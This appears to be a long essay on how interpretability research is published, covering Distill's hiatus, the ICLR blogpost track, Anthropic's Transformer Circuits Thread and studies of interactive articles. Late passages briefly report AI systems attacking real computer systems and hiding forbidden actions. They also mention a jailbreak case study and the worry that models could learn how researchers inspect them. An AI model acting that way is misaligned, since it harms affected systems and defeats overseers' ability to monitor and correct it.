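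This persuasively explains why they wanted to stop, but it doesn't fully answer the criticism. An independent decision about whether to publish protects readers from work that its authors overrate. When researchers publish on their own site, nobody expects independence, so nobody feels deceived, but readers have to find that protection somewhere else.

### Making room for others

The editors also feared that a weakened Distill would do harm. People who might run something similar, but better, could be holding back because Distill existed. People discussing the future of publishing cited it as an example of what a journal could do, but the editors no longer believed in that example. They also worried that they were encouraging others to aim for a level of editing that a devoted team had been unable to sustain for even a small number of articles.

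Distill's editors considered handing the journal over but decided against it, because they thought much of its value lay in a "weird and idiosyncratic vision" that they felt protective of. They left the template for Distill articles free for anyone to use. This made it easier to start a successor, but nobody got the chance to show that Distill itself could work under other management.

It is hard to establish whether Distill was discouraging others. The best evidence is *Blog Posts as Conference Contributions*, in which Bubeck, Dobre and colleagues proposed a rival format. They treated Distill as still active and explained how their scheme would differ, so its existence evidently did not deter them.

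### Explaining an idea and running a journal

Distill's editors had two jobs, and the hiatus notice describes the problems of both. Running a journal meant handling submissions, rejecting or sending back most of them, finding acting editors, judging prizes and defending the arrangement against suspicion. A researcher who publishes on a personal website has to do almost none of this.

An article still takes 100 hours of writing and drawing wherever it appears, and it still needs somebody who understands both the science and the design. Mentoring is part of this work too, because an editor who redrew an author's diagram was helping to explain the research. If the same person joins the project at the start as a colleague, the work may not take much less time, but the advice comes early enough to be useful, co-authorship is a normal way to credit the help, and nobody has to accept or reject a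 friend's article.

Distill's closure therefore suggests that volunteers with other jobs can't keep explaining strangers' research when they also have to judge it. It is only weak evidence that explaining research is unsustainable in general.

Money for full-time editors might have made a difference. One outside commentator has argued that the journal needed at least two who shared its vision, because training other people to that standard is itself a full-time job. At the top rate of 80 hours each, the 13 articles of 2020 would have needed 1,040 hours of mentoring. Two editors working 1,800 hours a year each would have had 3,600 hours, leaving plenty of time for submissions that were never published. One editor could also have mentored an author while the other decided whether to publish the article.

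But salaries would not have changed the minds of conservative institutions, and critics could still have complained about editors' articles unless the new editors stopped writing them. Distill would also have had to find people with the right mix of skills who were willing to edit instead of doing research, and the same commentator thought most researchers would be unwilling. As far as the editors' accounts show, Distill never tried paid editing, so the idea remains a reasonable guess.

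The editors are the best source on what they did and how it felt, since nobody else could have reported the conversations with authors they had to reject, or the articles they held back. Their evidence about causes is weaker. Several volunteers burned out, and the editors inferred from this that the journal's structure was partly to blame. But demanding unpaid work on top of a demanding job might burn out several volunteers under any structure. Accounts from rejected authors, or from people who had listed a Distill article in a job application, would help to settle the question.

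### The forecast of self-publication

The editors predicted that most kinds of article would end up on dedicated websites or on a hypothetical "Distill Arxiv". They pointed to David Ha, a machine-learning researcher who had already used Distill's template to publish articles on standalone sites, which gave authors from different institutions a neutral place to publish.

Self-publication is fast, and authors can use whatever format they like. The editors also expected it to improve reviewing. Authors who ask colleagues for comments have an incentive to speed up the process, and the colleagues can focus on helping because they have no decision to make. Formal reviewers often have too much to read and no stake in the result. The editors suggested saving organized review for controversial or important papers because, in their experience with discussion articles, reviewers put in far more effort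 when they thought a paper mattered.

They acknowledged that journal review can have benefits, such as giving feedback to junior researchers who have nobody else to ask. Informal review is weaker in this respect because it works best for people who already have expert colleagues.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, has taken up the style most directly. Its researchers have used it for book-length web guides such as *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* (2025), on training models across many processors. *Bringing paper to life*, the introduction to an article template on the company's site, places the project in "direct continuity" with Distill. Authors write in Markdown, a simple way of formatting plain text, without needing to know web programming. The template can also import documents from LaTeX, the system used to write most machine-learning papers, and produce a PDF automatically.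 These features reduce the effort that Distill's editors identified as the obstacle, although authors still have to come up with good figures. Anthropic's interpretability team also chose self-publication for the Thread.

Other successors kept some form of selection. The hiatus notice recommended VISxAI, a workshop on explaining AI through visualization, to authors looking for somewhere to submit. According to VISxAI (2024), the workshop aims to attract "explainables", interactive articles about how AI techniques work. *A Visual Exploration of Gaussian Processes*, an entry from its first year, later appeared in Distill in 2019. IEEE VIS, the visualization conference that hosts the workshop, accepted a ninth edition for its 2026 meeting in Boston. One of the organizers is Fred Hohman of Apple, who was first author on Distill's article about interactive articles.

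Bubeck and colleagues proposed a blog post track at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, on almost the same theory that Distill's editors had just abandoned. The track is a larger test of that theory. Bubeck and colleagues argued that few researchers keep up a blog because blogging earns less recognition than publishing papers, and that a conference's approval would help. They thought Distill had reached only a small part of the field because it had no connection with a big conference.

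They wanted posts to take less effort than Distill articles. In their proposal, they name the "100+ hours" in Distill's guidelines as something to avoid and describe elaborate interactive figures as daunting for most authors. Posts would be mostly static pages. The first rules also prohibited people from writing about their own or their institution's work, which made the track a place for specialist explainers.

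The first edition of ICLR's blogpost track, in 2022, received over 60 submissions and accepted 20, according to ICLR. For 2025, ICLR's *Announcing Accepted Blogposts* reports 96 submissions and 48 acceptances after double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers don't know each other's names. ICLR's fact sheet (2026) lists 58 posts in the poster sessions of the fifth edition, in 2026, which is more than Distill published in its lifetime.

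These numbers suggest that a recognized venue can still attract authors, which counts against the editors' view that venues hardly matter. But the organizers offered recognition and lowered the required effort at the same time, so the two effects can't be separated. The track is also tiny compared with the main conference. In 2025 there were 49 posts and 3,704 accepted papers (ICLR, 2025), or 1.3 posts per 100 papers. In 2026 there were 1.1 posts per 100 papers, with 5,357 papers accepted.

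The restriction on writing about one's own work has loosened since the first proposal. ICLR now asks authors to declare any conflict of interest and has reviewers judge whether the post is critical and objective enough, though authors still may not use a post to advertise their laboratory's past publications. The posts listed in ICLR's *BlogTrack 2026* (2026) include both distillation and new research. Clara Meister's post distills existing work by deriving a widely used method for splitting text into tokens, because Meister had never found a clean derivation of it. Shan Chen and colleagues present their own new experiments on getting a model to reason in the user's language. Researchers can evidently still write about methods they originated. A third post explains diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, and two of its authors, Yang Song and Stefano Ermon, had developed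 one of the approaches it covers.

Journals have also begun to return to the format. On 25 November 2025, TMLR, a peer-reviewed machine-learning journal, announced "Beyond PDF", a way of submitting articles as web pages with interactive figures and videos. TMLR now offers much of what Distill's founders said was missing in 2017, a conventional journal that can publish interactive figures, though its authors still need the time and skill to make them. In 2026, the new Alignment Journal, which has staff as well as an editorial board, started inviting selected authors to submit papers.

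## How interpretability groups publish, and who makes the articles

The Transformer Circuits Thread began as a substitute for Distill. Anthropic explains on the front page that its interpretability team would previously have submitted its articles to the journal. Because Distill was on hiatus, the team followed David Ha's example and built a website instead. It was inspired by the Circuits thread on vision models and wanted to turn transformer language models into computer programs that people can understand.

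Distill's founders, Olah and Carter, have both worked on the Transformer Circuits Thread. Olah was the corresponding author of its first article, and both are authors of two large papers from March 2025. At Anthropic they are colleagues of the people they help. Unlike at Distill, they can improve an article without having to accept or reject it.

### What the team has put on the site

By 3 December 2026 the team had posted at least 57 items. Anthropic's feed for the site lists 54 of them, up to July 2026, excluding a link to the Circuits thread in Distill. The other three are an article from August, a short update from October and the December statement of priorities.

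| Year | Full articles | Separate notes and essays | *Circuits Updates* | Tools, exercises and videos | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| 2022 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2023 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| 2024 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 13 |
| 2025 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 19 |
| 2026 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 17 | 15 | 20 | 5 | 57 |

Each of the *Circuits Updates* counts as one item, although some contain several notes. Other notes have their own pages, and two of these are cross-posts from Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. Deciding what counts as a full article takes some judgment, because the team describes many of the lesser items as informal or preliminary, but Anthropic labeled only two items "paper" on the home page, both from the first few months.

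The team publishes three or four full articles a year and a larger number of less formal pieces. Moving a few items between columns would not change this pattern. In 2024 it published only one full article, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, but 12 updates and notes.

Four of the five items the team posted in the first month were exercises, recordings of rough talks, and descriptions of two pieces of software, rather than articles. The team was building tools for making figures from the beginning. One of the two pieces of software, PySvelte, connects Python, which most machine-learning researchers use to run their experiments, to interactive diagrams on the web.

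### Notes for colleagues

The team started publishing *Circuits Updates* in May 2023, and has kept almost the same notice at the top since at least the August 2024 update. In it, the team asks researchers active in the field to treat the results like those of a colleague sharing thoughts or early experiments "for a few minutes at a lab meeting". The team expects to publish more about some of these results in the following months. Others are minor points that it will probably never write a paper about and might not otherwise have shared.

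A note can be a complete small study, despite the modest notice. In the November 2025 update, Purvi Goel and three colleagues investigated why Claude 3.5 Haiku gives wrong answers to users who say they have bad intentions. They collected 129 questions with two possible answers each, and paired every question with a statement that the user would do something harmful with the answer. The model answered every question correctly without the statement, but adding it reduced accuracy to 48.1%, about what guessing would give.

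Goel and colleagues traced the errors to attention. Features that detect harm were interacting with a refusal feature, so the model attended less to the correct answer. Suppressing that one feature brought accuracy back to 93%. A reviewer of a full paper might have objected to their studying only one model and one kind of question.

Some of the team's early ideas become full articles. In March 2025 the team reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku never used many of the connections between its features, even over millions of tokens. It suggested that these connections were interference, a side effect of packing many features into a limited space. In July it published a note exploring interference in a toy model. Seventeen months after the March report, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied interference in a one-layer transformer in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They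 scored each connection by how much it affects the model's output and by whether the effect helps. They also wrote that the team had offered its original suggestion without further evidence.

A named colleague usually edits each note. The opening notes of eight updates between August 2024 and June 2026 all credit at least one editor. Editors also write notes. For example, Harish Kamath edited a note by Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner in the May 2026 update, and Turner edited one that Kamath had co-written in the June update. The October 2025 update credits two editors for a single note. It is unclear how much an editor usually changes, or whether an editor can stop a note from appearing.

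This arrangement avoids Distill's worst difficulties, because the editor already knows the subject and the author, and the notice keeps readers' expectations low. But the editor is not independent, and the updates have still proved hard to sustain. The team called them monthly in August and September 2025, but it produced eight in 2024, seven in 2025 and only three in the first eleven months of 2026.

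### Two papers for several kinds of reader

On 27 March 2025 the team published two papers together. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for following a language model's computation on a single prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses the method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight model. The same 27 people wrote both papers, but their names are listed in a different order.

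The neurons of a language model are hard to interpret individually, so the team trained a model that is easier to interpret to imitate Haiku. This replacement model has 30 million features in place of the neurons, and on average only 235 of them are active per token. For a given prompt, a program calculates how strongly each active feature influences later features and the final output. This produces an attribution graph, in which arrows lead from the words of the prompt to the model's next word. A full graph is far too large to read, so the program removes the weaker parts. Researchers then group related features by hand and draw a simple diagram of how the groups interact.

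One prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the finished diagram, a box for Dallas leads to a box for Texas, which combines with a box for capitals to produce "Austin". A shortcut also leads straight from Dallas to Austin. The team tested the diagram on Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made Haiku output other state capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California ones made it output "Sacramento".

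Readers can choose how much detail they want. In a June 2025 interview on the Latent Space podcast, *The Utility of Interpretability*, Emmanuel Ameisen, the lead author of *Circuit Tracing*, agreed that a polished video of about two minutes was for a very wide audience. A blog post, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, covers the main findings. The case studies are for people who want to know what the team found and how good the evidence is. *Circuit Tracing*, the methods paper, is for people who want to judge or use the technique, though it advises anyone interested mainly in findings and limitations to skip the section on evaluation.

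Each case study is accompanied by the interactive graph that the researchers used in their work. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the graph takes some time to learn, but say that readers can follow the paper without it. Sceptical readers can use it to see the detail behind the simple diagram.

The methods paper also has displays for sceptical readers. The team shows 50 randomly chosen features from each of the two models it studied, which is useful because it picked the case studies for being interesting. For the smaller model, readers can explore the connections among all 2,931 features that are prominent in adding two-digit numbers. The team also plotted how features behave across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and found some of its own mistakes this way. For instance, it had taken one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", but the feature detects a number ending in 6 plus a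 number ending in 9.

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their clear presentation leaves things out. They describe the diagrams as "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications", and report that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples in the paper are the successes, so readers who remember only the Dallas diagram will probably overestimate how well researchers understand Haiku.

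The interactive graphs only partly correct this impression. *Circuit Tracing* leaves readers to verify that the groups of features make sense, and the graphs let them try. But for the case studies, the team pruned the graphs an extra time to make them easier to explore, and marked features of interest beforehand so that the program would keep them. Readers looking for something the team overlooked are therefore searching a graph shaped partly by the team's own interests. The experiments on Haiku are a better check because the team chose its groups of features before measuring the effects of changing them, so it could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

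Readers could not at first make their own attribution graphs, and they still can't inspect Haiku's internals. On 29 May 2025, Anthropic (2025) released a library that produces the graphs for popular models with public weights. Participants in the company's Fellows programme led the project with Decode Research. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* describes how its website generates and hosts the graphs on demand, so readers don't have to install anything. Simon Willison, a software developer, had already welcomed the papers' publication as mobile-friendly web pages rather than PDFs.

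### Who does the work

The Thread's first article has 25 authors. Three are marked as core research contributors and four as core infrastructure contributors, with Nelson Elhage in both groups. The contribution statement for *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* divides the work further, with separate headings for methodology, infrastructure and tools, the interactive graph interface, the case studies, and the writing and review of the paper. A listed author may therefore have built the display or the computing system without making the discovery or writing any of the text. It makes more sense to say that a team is explaining its own work than that each author is.

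People not listed as authors also contributed. Lindsey and colleagues thank 35 people for comments on an early version. They also thank Anthropic's communications staff, especially Stuart Ritchie, for helping to explain the work to the public.

Ameisen gives the fullest description of how the team makes its figures. The team first collected its experimental results as fast as it could, then had people test them until it believed them, and only then worked on presentation. Researchers sketched each diagram on a whiteboard, turned the sketch into rough code, and laid out the boxes and arrows by hand. Specialists who had worked on data visualization for years built tools that let the other researchers make diagrams. Ameisen, who is not one of these specialists, reported having "spent a good amount of time aligning arrows".

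At Anthropic, the specialists mainly make tools, and the person who ran an experiment draws its diagram. For *Why Momentum Really Works*, by contrast, Carter completely redesigned many of the figures. Time spent on a tool can help with every later figure, whereas a Distill editor's time usually helped with one article.

Ameisen's account also limits the argument that interpretability researchers can publish displays with little extra work because they need them for their own research. The argument holds for the interactive graphs. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the raw graphs were not much use until the team had a good interface, which they rank among their most important contributions. Ameisen said the interface took much more work than the diagrams. But the diagrams that provide most of the explanation were extra work, and the researchers made each one separately for their readers.

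Ameisen did not say how many hours the work took in total. When the interviewer suggested a month, Ameisen replied that it depends, and that these papers were not typical because the team had published a huge methods paper and ten case studies at once. A later note re-examined one of the case studies, in which a user tricks the model into giving dangerous instructions. Ameisen had not worked on it and was not certain, but thought that its experiment and diagram had taken a few days, and the diagram alone probably less.

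The later note was quicker partly because the team already had the tools. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one or two hours, though further checks take longer. These times apply when the method works. The first article with a new method is therefore a poor guide to how long the tenth will take, and a note written in two days doesn't show that any group could write one that quickly.

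When Latent Space's interviewer asked why all this was worth the trouble, Ameisen said that the team wants more people to work on interpretability, and that readers who would give up on a conventional paper full of equations might stay with an illustrated article and then try something on a model of their own. At a team meeting, someone had asked how many people were there at least partly because they had found one of these papers compelling, and Ameisen was surprised to see everyone raise a hand.

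A possible drawback of publishing is that later models could learn how researchers inspect a model's workings, because the articles end up in the text companies use to train them. Ameisen said the team discusses this trade-off over dinner and has so far leaned towards publishing.

The show of hands is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the articles recruit people, because everybody in the room had already joined the team. The result would have been the same whether the papers had drawn in one reader in ten or one in ten thousand. The room didn't include people who read an article and lost interest, or people who chose other kinds of alignment research after reading ordinary papers. The question also didn't separate the effect of the format from that of the findings, since a discovery about how Claude plans a poem might have been compelling in a PDF.

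Ameisen's own history is mixed evidence. Ameisen followed the field as an outsider while training Claude models in another part of Anthropic, and found many of its papers beautiful. Ameisen was therefore a reader before joining, as the team would hope, but worried about whether methods tested on tiny models would ever work on real ones, a doubt that no figure could resolve. Ameisen gave the rest of the account as a lead author promoting a new paper, on a team that already employed visualization specialists. Ameisen knows how the figures were made and has little reason to exaggerate the time spent aligning arrows, but can't say what a group without those specialists would achieve. Ameisen did advise outsiders that they don't need the full polished presentation.

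### Goodfire and Google DeepMind

Goodfire's practice is close to Anthropic's. Tigges and colleagues published their article on neurons in November 2026 as a web page with an illustrated guide to its four main parts: how a neuron is built, how rarely it matters, how briefly one can describe it, and how well one can predict it. Readers can also download a PDF or a plain-text version that is easy to give to an AI. The article has five authors, so interactive articles don't require as many as 27.

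Goodfire had released Cammarata's more general essay a few weeks earlier, and many readers had already made up their minds. *I Can See Everything* quotes an OpenAI employee who thought the essay might mark one of the most important days in the history of deep learning, and another observer who noticed that interpretability researchers were calling it "fine". The essay included evidence, some of it from preliminary checks, but specialists could not yet examine the full technical case. Anthropic had avoided this problem in March 2025 by publishing its methods and case studies on the same day.

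Google DeepMind's interpretability team also explains its own work, but usually with much simpler production. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, is a post on the discussion site LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum. It has eight authors, opens with a bulleted summary and takes about 32 minutes to read. Readers can post disagreements on the same page, where there are 41 comments. The post is part of a series of progress updates that also includes one on disappointing results with sparse autoencoders.

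A forum post is a sensible choice for such material, because there is little to draw in a strategy and a team is unlikely to spend weeks on figures for a method it is giving up. If polished articles were the only acceptable way to publish, results like these might never appear. Anthropic's short notes serve some of the same purposes.

Individual taste doesn't fully explain the difference between the two teams. Nanda co-wrote the Thread's first article, Callum McDougall co-wrote the March 2025 papers, and both co-wrote the Google DeepMind post. They evidently adapted to the team they were in and the material they had.

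### Changes in 2026

Interpretability work at Anthropic now appears on several sites. Anthropic's *Research* page listed 35 interpretability posts in December 2026, alongside the company's work on other subjects. Shone and Dunlap published their Fellows project, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), on the Alignment Science Blog on 23 November, although its subject would have suited the Thread. They ask whether researchers gave up on single neurons too soon. One neuron they studied, in a publicly available model, helps produce the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. But a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Their opening summary explains three objections and their answers in plain language, and their first figure is an ordinary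 image.

The Thread's October 2026 update does little more than point readers to work by Ayonrinde and Lindsey on improving the Jacobian lens, a tool the team introduced in July for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. The original lens estimates how small changes at a middle layer would affect the output and averages the estimates over many positions in many texts, but some positions add a lot of noise. The new version sorts the positions into clusters and learns how much weight to give each cluster, which in practice mostly means discarding the noisy ones.

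Ayonrinde and Lindsey cover this in two paragraphs and credit no editor. Their full write-up is on LessWrong, the code is on GitHub, the finished lenses are on Hugging Face, and an interactive demo is on Neuronpedia.

Using other sites in this way makes an interactive article easier to produce. Neuronpedia already has the display, so researchers on a short fellowship don't need a specialist's help to give readers something to explore. The disadvantage is that the explanation and the demonstration are on different pages. Goh's article on momentum put the sliders next to the sentences that explained what to look for, but a reader who opens a demonstration on its own has to know that already.

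On 3 December 2026 Lindsey explained why the team had turned towards present-day safety work over the past year. Much of its research now aims to be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have seriously misbehaved, including by attacking real computer systems and trying to hide forbidden actions. Lindsey sees a growing need for investigations of such incidents and for "legible public communication about the causes of misalignment".

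A shorter horizon seems likely to lead to fewer long articles, though this is an inference. A reference article becomes worth the effort over years, as other researchers learn from it and build on it. If a team needs an answer about a particular model within months, and a new model will replace that one soon afterwards, the team has less reason to spend weeks on figures.

The publication record doesn't show such a decline so far. Lindsey dates the change to the past year, and in 2026 the team published four full articles by the end of August, compared with five in all of 2025. The number of *Circuits Updates* fell much more, from seven to three. The team may be saving time on small notes, or sending them to other sites, while still writing up its main results at length. But some articles from early 2026 probably report work that began under the old priorities, so 2027 will be a better test.

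Public explanations of incidents are also a different kind of writing. Lindsey's two examples are on Anthropic's main site, where readers include people who don't know what a feature is and want to know what went wrong, perhaps within days. A clear account would probably help them more than an interactive graph. Anthropic's researchers will still have to do much of the explaining, because outsiders can't examine the inside of an unreleased or private model. But they will be explaining failures of their own company's product, so readers will have more reason to want an independent check.

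The team's newer methods may also reduce the need for drawings. In May 2026 the team published a method that trains Claude to translate its internal state into ordinary language. Researchers can quote the sentences this produces, though they still have to show that the sentences are accurate. Three days earlier, the team had released HeadVis, an interactive display for studying how attention heads behave.

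## Experiments on readers, explainers and AI-written explanations

Most testimony about interactive articles comes from people who make and like them. Experiments on readers are a fairer test, and their results are mixed. Even Fred Hohman, first author of Distill's 2020 review of interactive articles, claimed only "a moderate boost in information retention" for such techniques in an interview with the journalism site Storybench.

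### What a control adds to a figure

Some interactive figures, such as Goh's sliders, show information that isn't on the page until readers ask for it. Others only highlight information already on the page. *Does Interaction Improve Bayesian Reasoning with Visualization?* (Mosca, Ottley and Chang, 2021) tested the second kind on a problem that both doctors and patients find hard.

In the problem, 6 people out of 100 have a disease, and 4 of them test positive, as do 16 of the 94 healthy people. Participants had to work out how many people test positive (20) and how many of those have the disease (4). All 472 participants got the problem as text, along with an array of 100 icons coloured by disease and test result. About half also got checkboxes for hiding groups of icons, so they could hide everyone who tested negative. Of the participants with checkboxes, 53% answered both parts correctly,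 compared with 57% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Only 43% of the people who had checkboxes used them. Of those who did, 70% got the right answer, compared with 40% of those who didn't. A likelier explanation for this gap than the checkboxes themselves is that careful people are more inclined both to use them and to answer correctly. If the checkboxes had made their users more accurate without affecting anyone else, the group that had them should have done better overall than the group without them, but it didn't. Mosca and colleagues also suspected that some participants were clicking through the study to get paid.

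They then tried five kinds of control on another 1,980 people, and none did significantly better than the static figure. One, which highlighted the matching icons when the reader's mouse passed over the text, significantly reduced accuracy among people who were good at spatial puzzles. This second comparison is weaker because they reused the first study's static group, whose members had seen different instructions and earned a higher base payment.

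In *Patient-centered visualization of multistage cancer treatment trajectories* (2026), too, readers did better with a static redesign than with an interactive version. The paper compares three timelines of a patient's treatment. Readers answered 82% of the questions correctly with the original, 87% with the static redesign and 81% with the interactive version. They also took longer over each question with the interactive version than with the redesign, about 32 seconds compared with 26, and felt less sure of their answers.

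In *Do Interactive Simulations in Journal Articles Promote Learning?*, Patel, Kuo and Wenzel gave undergraduates a psychology article with images, videos or simulations of the experimental tasks it described. Students who used the simulations scored higher on a test afterwards. This makes sense, because trying a task teaches readers things about it that are tedious to put into words. The students were novices, though, and researchers may benefit less because they can often picture an experiment from a written description.

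The study closest to technical research is Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues (2026), in *Explorable Proofs*. They built a prototype that lets readers run a written mathematical proof on numbers of their choice. One of its theorems is that n(n+1)(n+2)(n+3) + 1 is a perfect square for every whole number n. The proof multiplies the outer pair and the inner pair separately:

p = n(n+3) = n² + 3n
(n+1)(n+2) = n² + 3n + 2 = p + 2

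The whole expression is then p(p+2) + 1, which equals (p+1)². A reader who sets n to 1 sees p become 4 and the total become 4 × 6 + 1 = 25. Clicking a statement shows which earlier steps it relies on. Readers can also choose a value that violates a theorem's assumptions and see which step fails.

Sixteen computer science students spent 15 minutes on one pair of theorems with this tool, and 15 minutes on another pair with static proofs and a chatbot, Google's Gemini. They then answered questions from memory, averaging 2.59 out of 3 after using the tool and 1.67 after using the chatbot. An instructor who didn't know which method the students had used compared their descriptions of the proofs, and preferred those written after using the tool in 77.5% of comparisons for one pair of theorems and 90% for the other. But the tool didn't help students put a proof's shuffled steps back in order. They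 placed 59% of the steps correctly after using it and 64% after using the chatbot.

These differences are large for such a small study, and AI alone doesn't explain them, since both groups had some help from it. However, the test favoured the tool, which has features for two of the things tested: how the steps depend on each other and using examples to check a premise. The instructor also rewarded precise notation, which the tool keeps visible. Kambhamettu and colleagues mention an earlier project, e-Proofs, whose annotated videos of proofs were popular with students but produced no measured gain in comprehension.

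Goh's sliders and Anthropic's attribution graphs are much more like the proofs and simulations than the checkboxes, because they hold far more than a printed page could show. Mosca and colleagues make the same distinction, and consider the value of interaction fairly clear when there is too much data for one screen. Their results are a reason to be careful about adding controls to a diagram that readers can already understand at a glance.

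### Preference, placement and use

Readers tend to like interactive material, but this is poor evidence that they understand it better. In *A Comparative Study of Static, Scrollytelling, and Chatbot Visualization Onboarding Techniques* (2026), 20 of 25 participants preferred an interactive introduction to a static one, and 17 said it made the material easier to recall, though they were judging their own memories. *Juicy or Dry?* (2025) compares plain interactive infographics with versions that had extra animation and sound. The richer versions had more emotional appeal and led to slightly better recall, but some readers felt overwhelmed, and an animation of falling burger ingredients delayed readers who were trying to get to the text.

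Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *!nteractivesPub*, compared an interactive research article with a PDF of the same text. Eight people read each version. Those with the interactive article rated their own understanding at 4.24 out of 5, compared with 3.87 for those with the PDF. The paper reports this difference as statistically significant at the 0.05 level. But given the group sizes and the reported spread of ratings, a standard test gives a probability of about 0.2 that a gap this large would arise by chance. The ratings were based on statements such as one that journal articles look like an unfamiliar language, so they measured confidence more than comprehension.

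The more useful finding is that readers opened more of the material when it was all in the article. Both versions offered the same text, videos and working demos, but readers of the PDF had to follow a link or scan a code to reach the videos and demos. They opened 1.2 of these three kinds of material on average, compared with about two for readers who had everything in the article. This counts against the recent habit among interpretability researchers of publishing a write-up on one site and its demo on Neuronpedia, even though that takes less work.

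Outside the laboratory, hardly anyone has published figures on how many readers use the controls. The 6,000 people who had opened Distill's notebooks by 2018 were about 3% of readers, which implies that those articles had around 200,000 readers. Using a notebook takes more effort than moving a slider, so the share who tried the diagrams was probably higher. Conlen, Kale and Heer (2019) showed in *Capture & Analysis of Active Reading Behaviors for Interactive Articles* that authors can measure such use. They recorded over 50,000 reading sessions on three interactive articles and compared what people did on phones and on desktop computers. In a later thesis, *Authoring and Publishing Interactive Articles*, Conlen argued that authors get little guidance on design partly because evidence of real use is scarce.

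Whether an interactive figure saves more time than it takes to build depends heavily on the share of readers who use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a figure takes 40 hours to build and saves 20 minutes for each reader who uses it. If 43% of readers use it, as in the checkbox experiment, it needs about 280 readers to save as much time as it took to build. If 3% do, it needs 4,000. Interactive figures in an article for a few hundred specialists are therefore worth building only if a good share of those readers will use the controls. That is more likely when readers came to examine the evidence than when they followed a link from social media.

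### Experts and beginners as teachers

Writers also have to judge what readers will find hard, and Olah thought experts misjudge this. In *The Curse of Expertise* (1999), Pamela Hinds tested the idea by asking people with different amounts of experience to predict how long novices would need for a complex task. Those with more expertise made worse predictions and tended to underestimate the time. Techniques meant to correct the bias did little. In a second study, Hinds controlled how much expertise people acquired, and the more expert participants again made worse predictions. People with intermediate skill may be the best judges.

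On this evidence, researchers who explain their own work will probably underestimate how long a reader needs. Trying harder may not help, since the experts' estimates were hard to correct. It would be safer to watch someone else read the draft, ideally a colleague who learned the subject recently.

In a second experiment, reported in *Bothered by Abstraction* (2001), Hinds, Michael Patterson and Jeffrey Pfeffer had experts and beginners teach novices to wire an electronic circuit. The experts' instructions contained more abstract and advanced statements and fewer concrete ones. Novices taught by beginners did better on the task they had been taught, but those taught by experts did better on a different task in the same field. The abstract ideas were apparently harder to use at first but more useful later.

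Reading research can resemble either of these tasks, depending on the reader's goal. A reader who wants to reproduce one attribution graph is like the novice wiring the same circuit, and might do best with a tutorial by someone who has just learned the method. A reader who wants to apply the method to a new model needs the ideas to transfer. Researchers who explain their own methods write mainly for the second kind of reader, so their abstraction may be less of a fault than it seems.

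Neither experiment tested research articles. The teachers gave instructions for a practical task, and they had neither months to redraft them nor colleagues to point out the confusing parts. The experts were also explaining circuit wiring, which they had not invented. Someone who comes up with a new idea may know it only in the rough form in which it first worked, and Olah and Carter argued, in part, that explaining the idea would improve that form.

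*PNAS*, a general science journal, publishes a short lay summary with each paper's abstract. *From complexity to clarity* (Markowitz, 2024) found that these summaries used simpler language than the abstracts, but only slightly. The researchers who did the work also wrote the summaries, as Markowitz explained in an article on the technology site Stuff. When Markowitz had the language model GPT-4 write summaries from the same abstracts, the average gain in simplicity more than doubled. GPT-4 used more common words, such as "job" instead of "occupation".

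The scientists were writing for outsiders but still changed little, as one would expect from Hinds's results. They may also have had a reason not to simplify more, since readers of the simpler summaries thought the scientists more credible and trustworthy but less intelligent. This gives some support to Olah and Carter's suspicion that researchers like their work to look difficult. However, a *PNAS* summary is very short, and many authors probably write it quickly at the end, so it is a poor guide to what they could do in an article they cared about.

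### Whether people understand AI-written explanations

Readers can understand a summary less well even when it scores as easier to read. In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (2025), Guo, Sohn and colleagues took 50 biomedical abstracts, each with a human-written plain summary, and had a language model write six more summaries of each. The AI versions scored as easier on standard readability formulas. The 150 lay participants judged the two kinds about equally good, but they answered multiple-choice questions more accurately after reading the human-written summaries.

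The participants were crowd workers, and only about a third of their responses passed the strictest checks on attention and speed. Guo and colleagues based the main comparison on a larger set that included responses that failed those checks, so careless answers may have made the results less reliable. Even so, the results are a good reason to distrust readability scores, including those in the *PNAS* comparison.

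In *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), lay readers scored higher on comprehension, on average, with a newer model's help than with expert-written summaries. Fifty people read three expert summaries of medical reviews from Cochrane, which is known for careful reviews of evidence. For three other reviews, they asked a chatbot based on GPT-5.2 at least three questions before it wrote each of them a summary. Their average scores were 9.83 with the AI and 9.03 with the expert summaries. Of the 50, 27 did better with the AI and 13 did worse.

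It isn't clear what made the difference. The AI summaries also differed in length and style, and asking questions gave people more time with the subject. Everyone read the expert summaries first, so practice may have helped, although Chan and colleagues found no steady improvement within either half of the study. The results also cover only the 50 people who stayed to the end, out of 83 who completed the first stage. The study suggests that a conversation followed by a tailored summary can work better for lay readers than one fixed text, but researchers can't hold that conversation with every reader of their work.

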